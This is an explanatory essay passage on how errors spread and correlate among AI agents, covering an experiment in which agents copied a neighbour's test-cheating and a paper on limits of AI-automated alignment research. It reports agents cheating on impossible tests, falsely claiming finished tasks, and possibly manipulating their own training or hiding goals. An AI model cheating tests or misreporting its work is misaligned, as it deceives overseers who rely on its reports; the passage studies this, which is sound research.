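Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem in the same experiment, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

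The agents in Christiano's scheme also talk before they vote. In Vaid's experiments, contact between agents both helped and hurt. With one cheater and no label on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Discussion can therefore make a group more reliable if a warning arrives before the system has approved the bad work.

### Adding up evidence that shares its flaws

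*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute co-written by Irving, applies the problem of correlated errors to AI safety research. It considers a plan in which AI agents do most of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper argues that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the research agents tries to sabotage it.

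One reason is that training affects which errors remain. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 reports, and reviewers can spot 90 of them. Training that rewards the reviewers' approval could eliminate those 90 and leave the other ten. The error rate would fall from 10% to 1%, but further review of the same kind would catch none of the remaining mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing had a similar effect on their programs.

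The argument applies to work that people have to judge, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. It is weaker when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematical proof. The paper gives examples of current agents cheating on impossible tests and falsely reporting that they have finished a task, but says many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. It does not measure how quickly training makes them harder to find.

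The other reason is that individually sound results can be combined incorrectly. Ten papers might each support the conclusion that the new agent is safe, and each have a 10% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, all ten papers would be misleading only once in 10 billion cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them all, the probability that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is correct, a reader who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

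AI agents may share more of these flaws than human researchers do because they can have the same weights and training data. They can also produce so many papers that nobody can trace all the connections. Comparing papers in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. For example, suppose two fair coin flips decide whether a and b are on, and c is on exactly when a and b differ. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper based on the assumption that it could not do so becomes unreliable at once.

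Debate and Christiano's amplification divide a hard question into easier ones, but *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* finds no satisfactory method in either for recombining answers that are uncertain and correlated. An agent could select a few key papers for people to read, but readers would have to trust its selection. One proposal is for an agent to produce a small set of new results that summarise a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the summary, and its success would show how much information the summary preserved. This would make the evidence easier to review, though a flaw shared by all the original papers could survive in the summary.

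Li and Hai could measure correlations and adjust for them because they knew the correct answer to every item. Nobody has an answer key for whether a new kind of agent is safe. The closest substitute suggested in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is to test agents on finished research too recent to be in their training data. The testers would know how the research turned out, so they could see which mistakes the agents share and which of those mistakes human reviewers miss.
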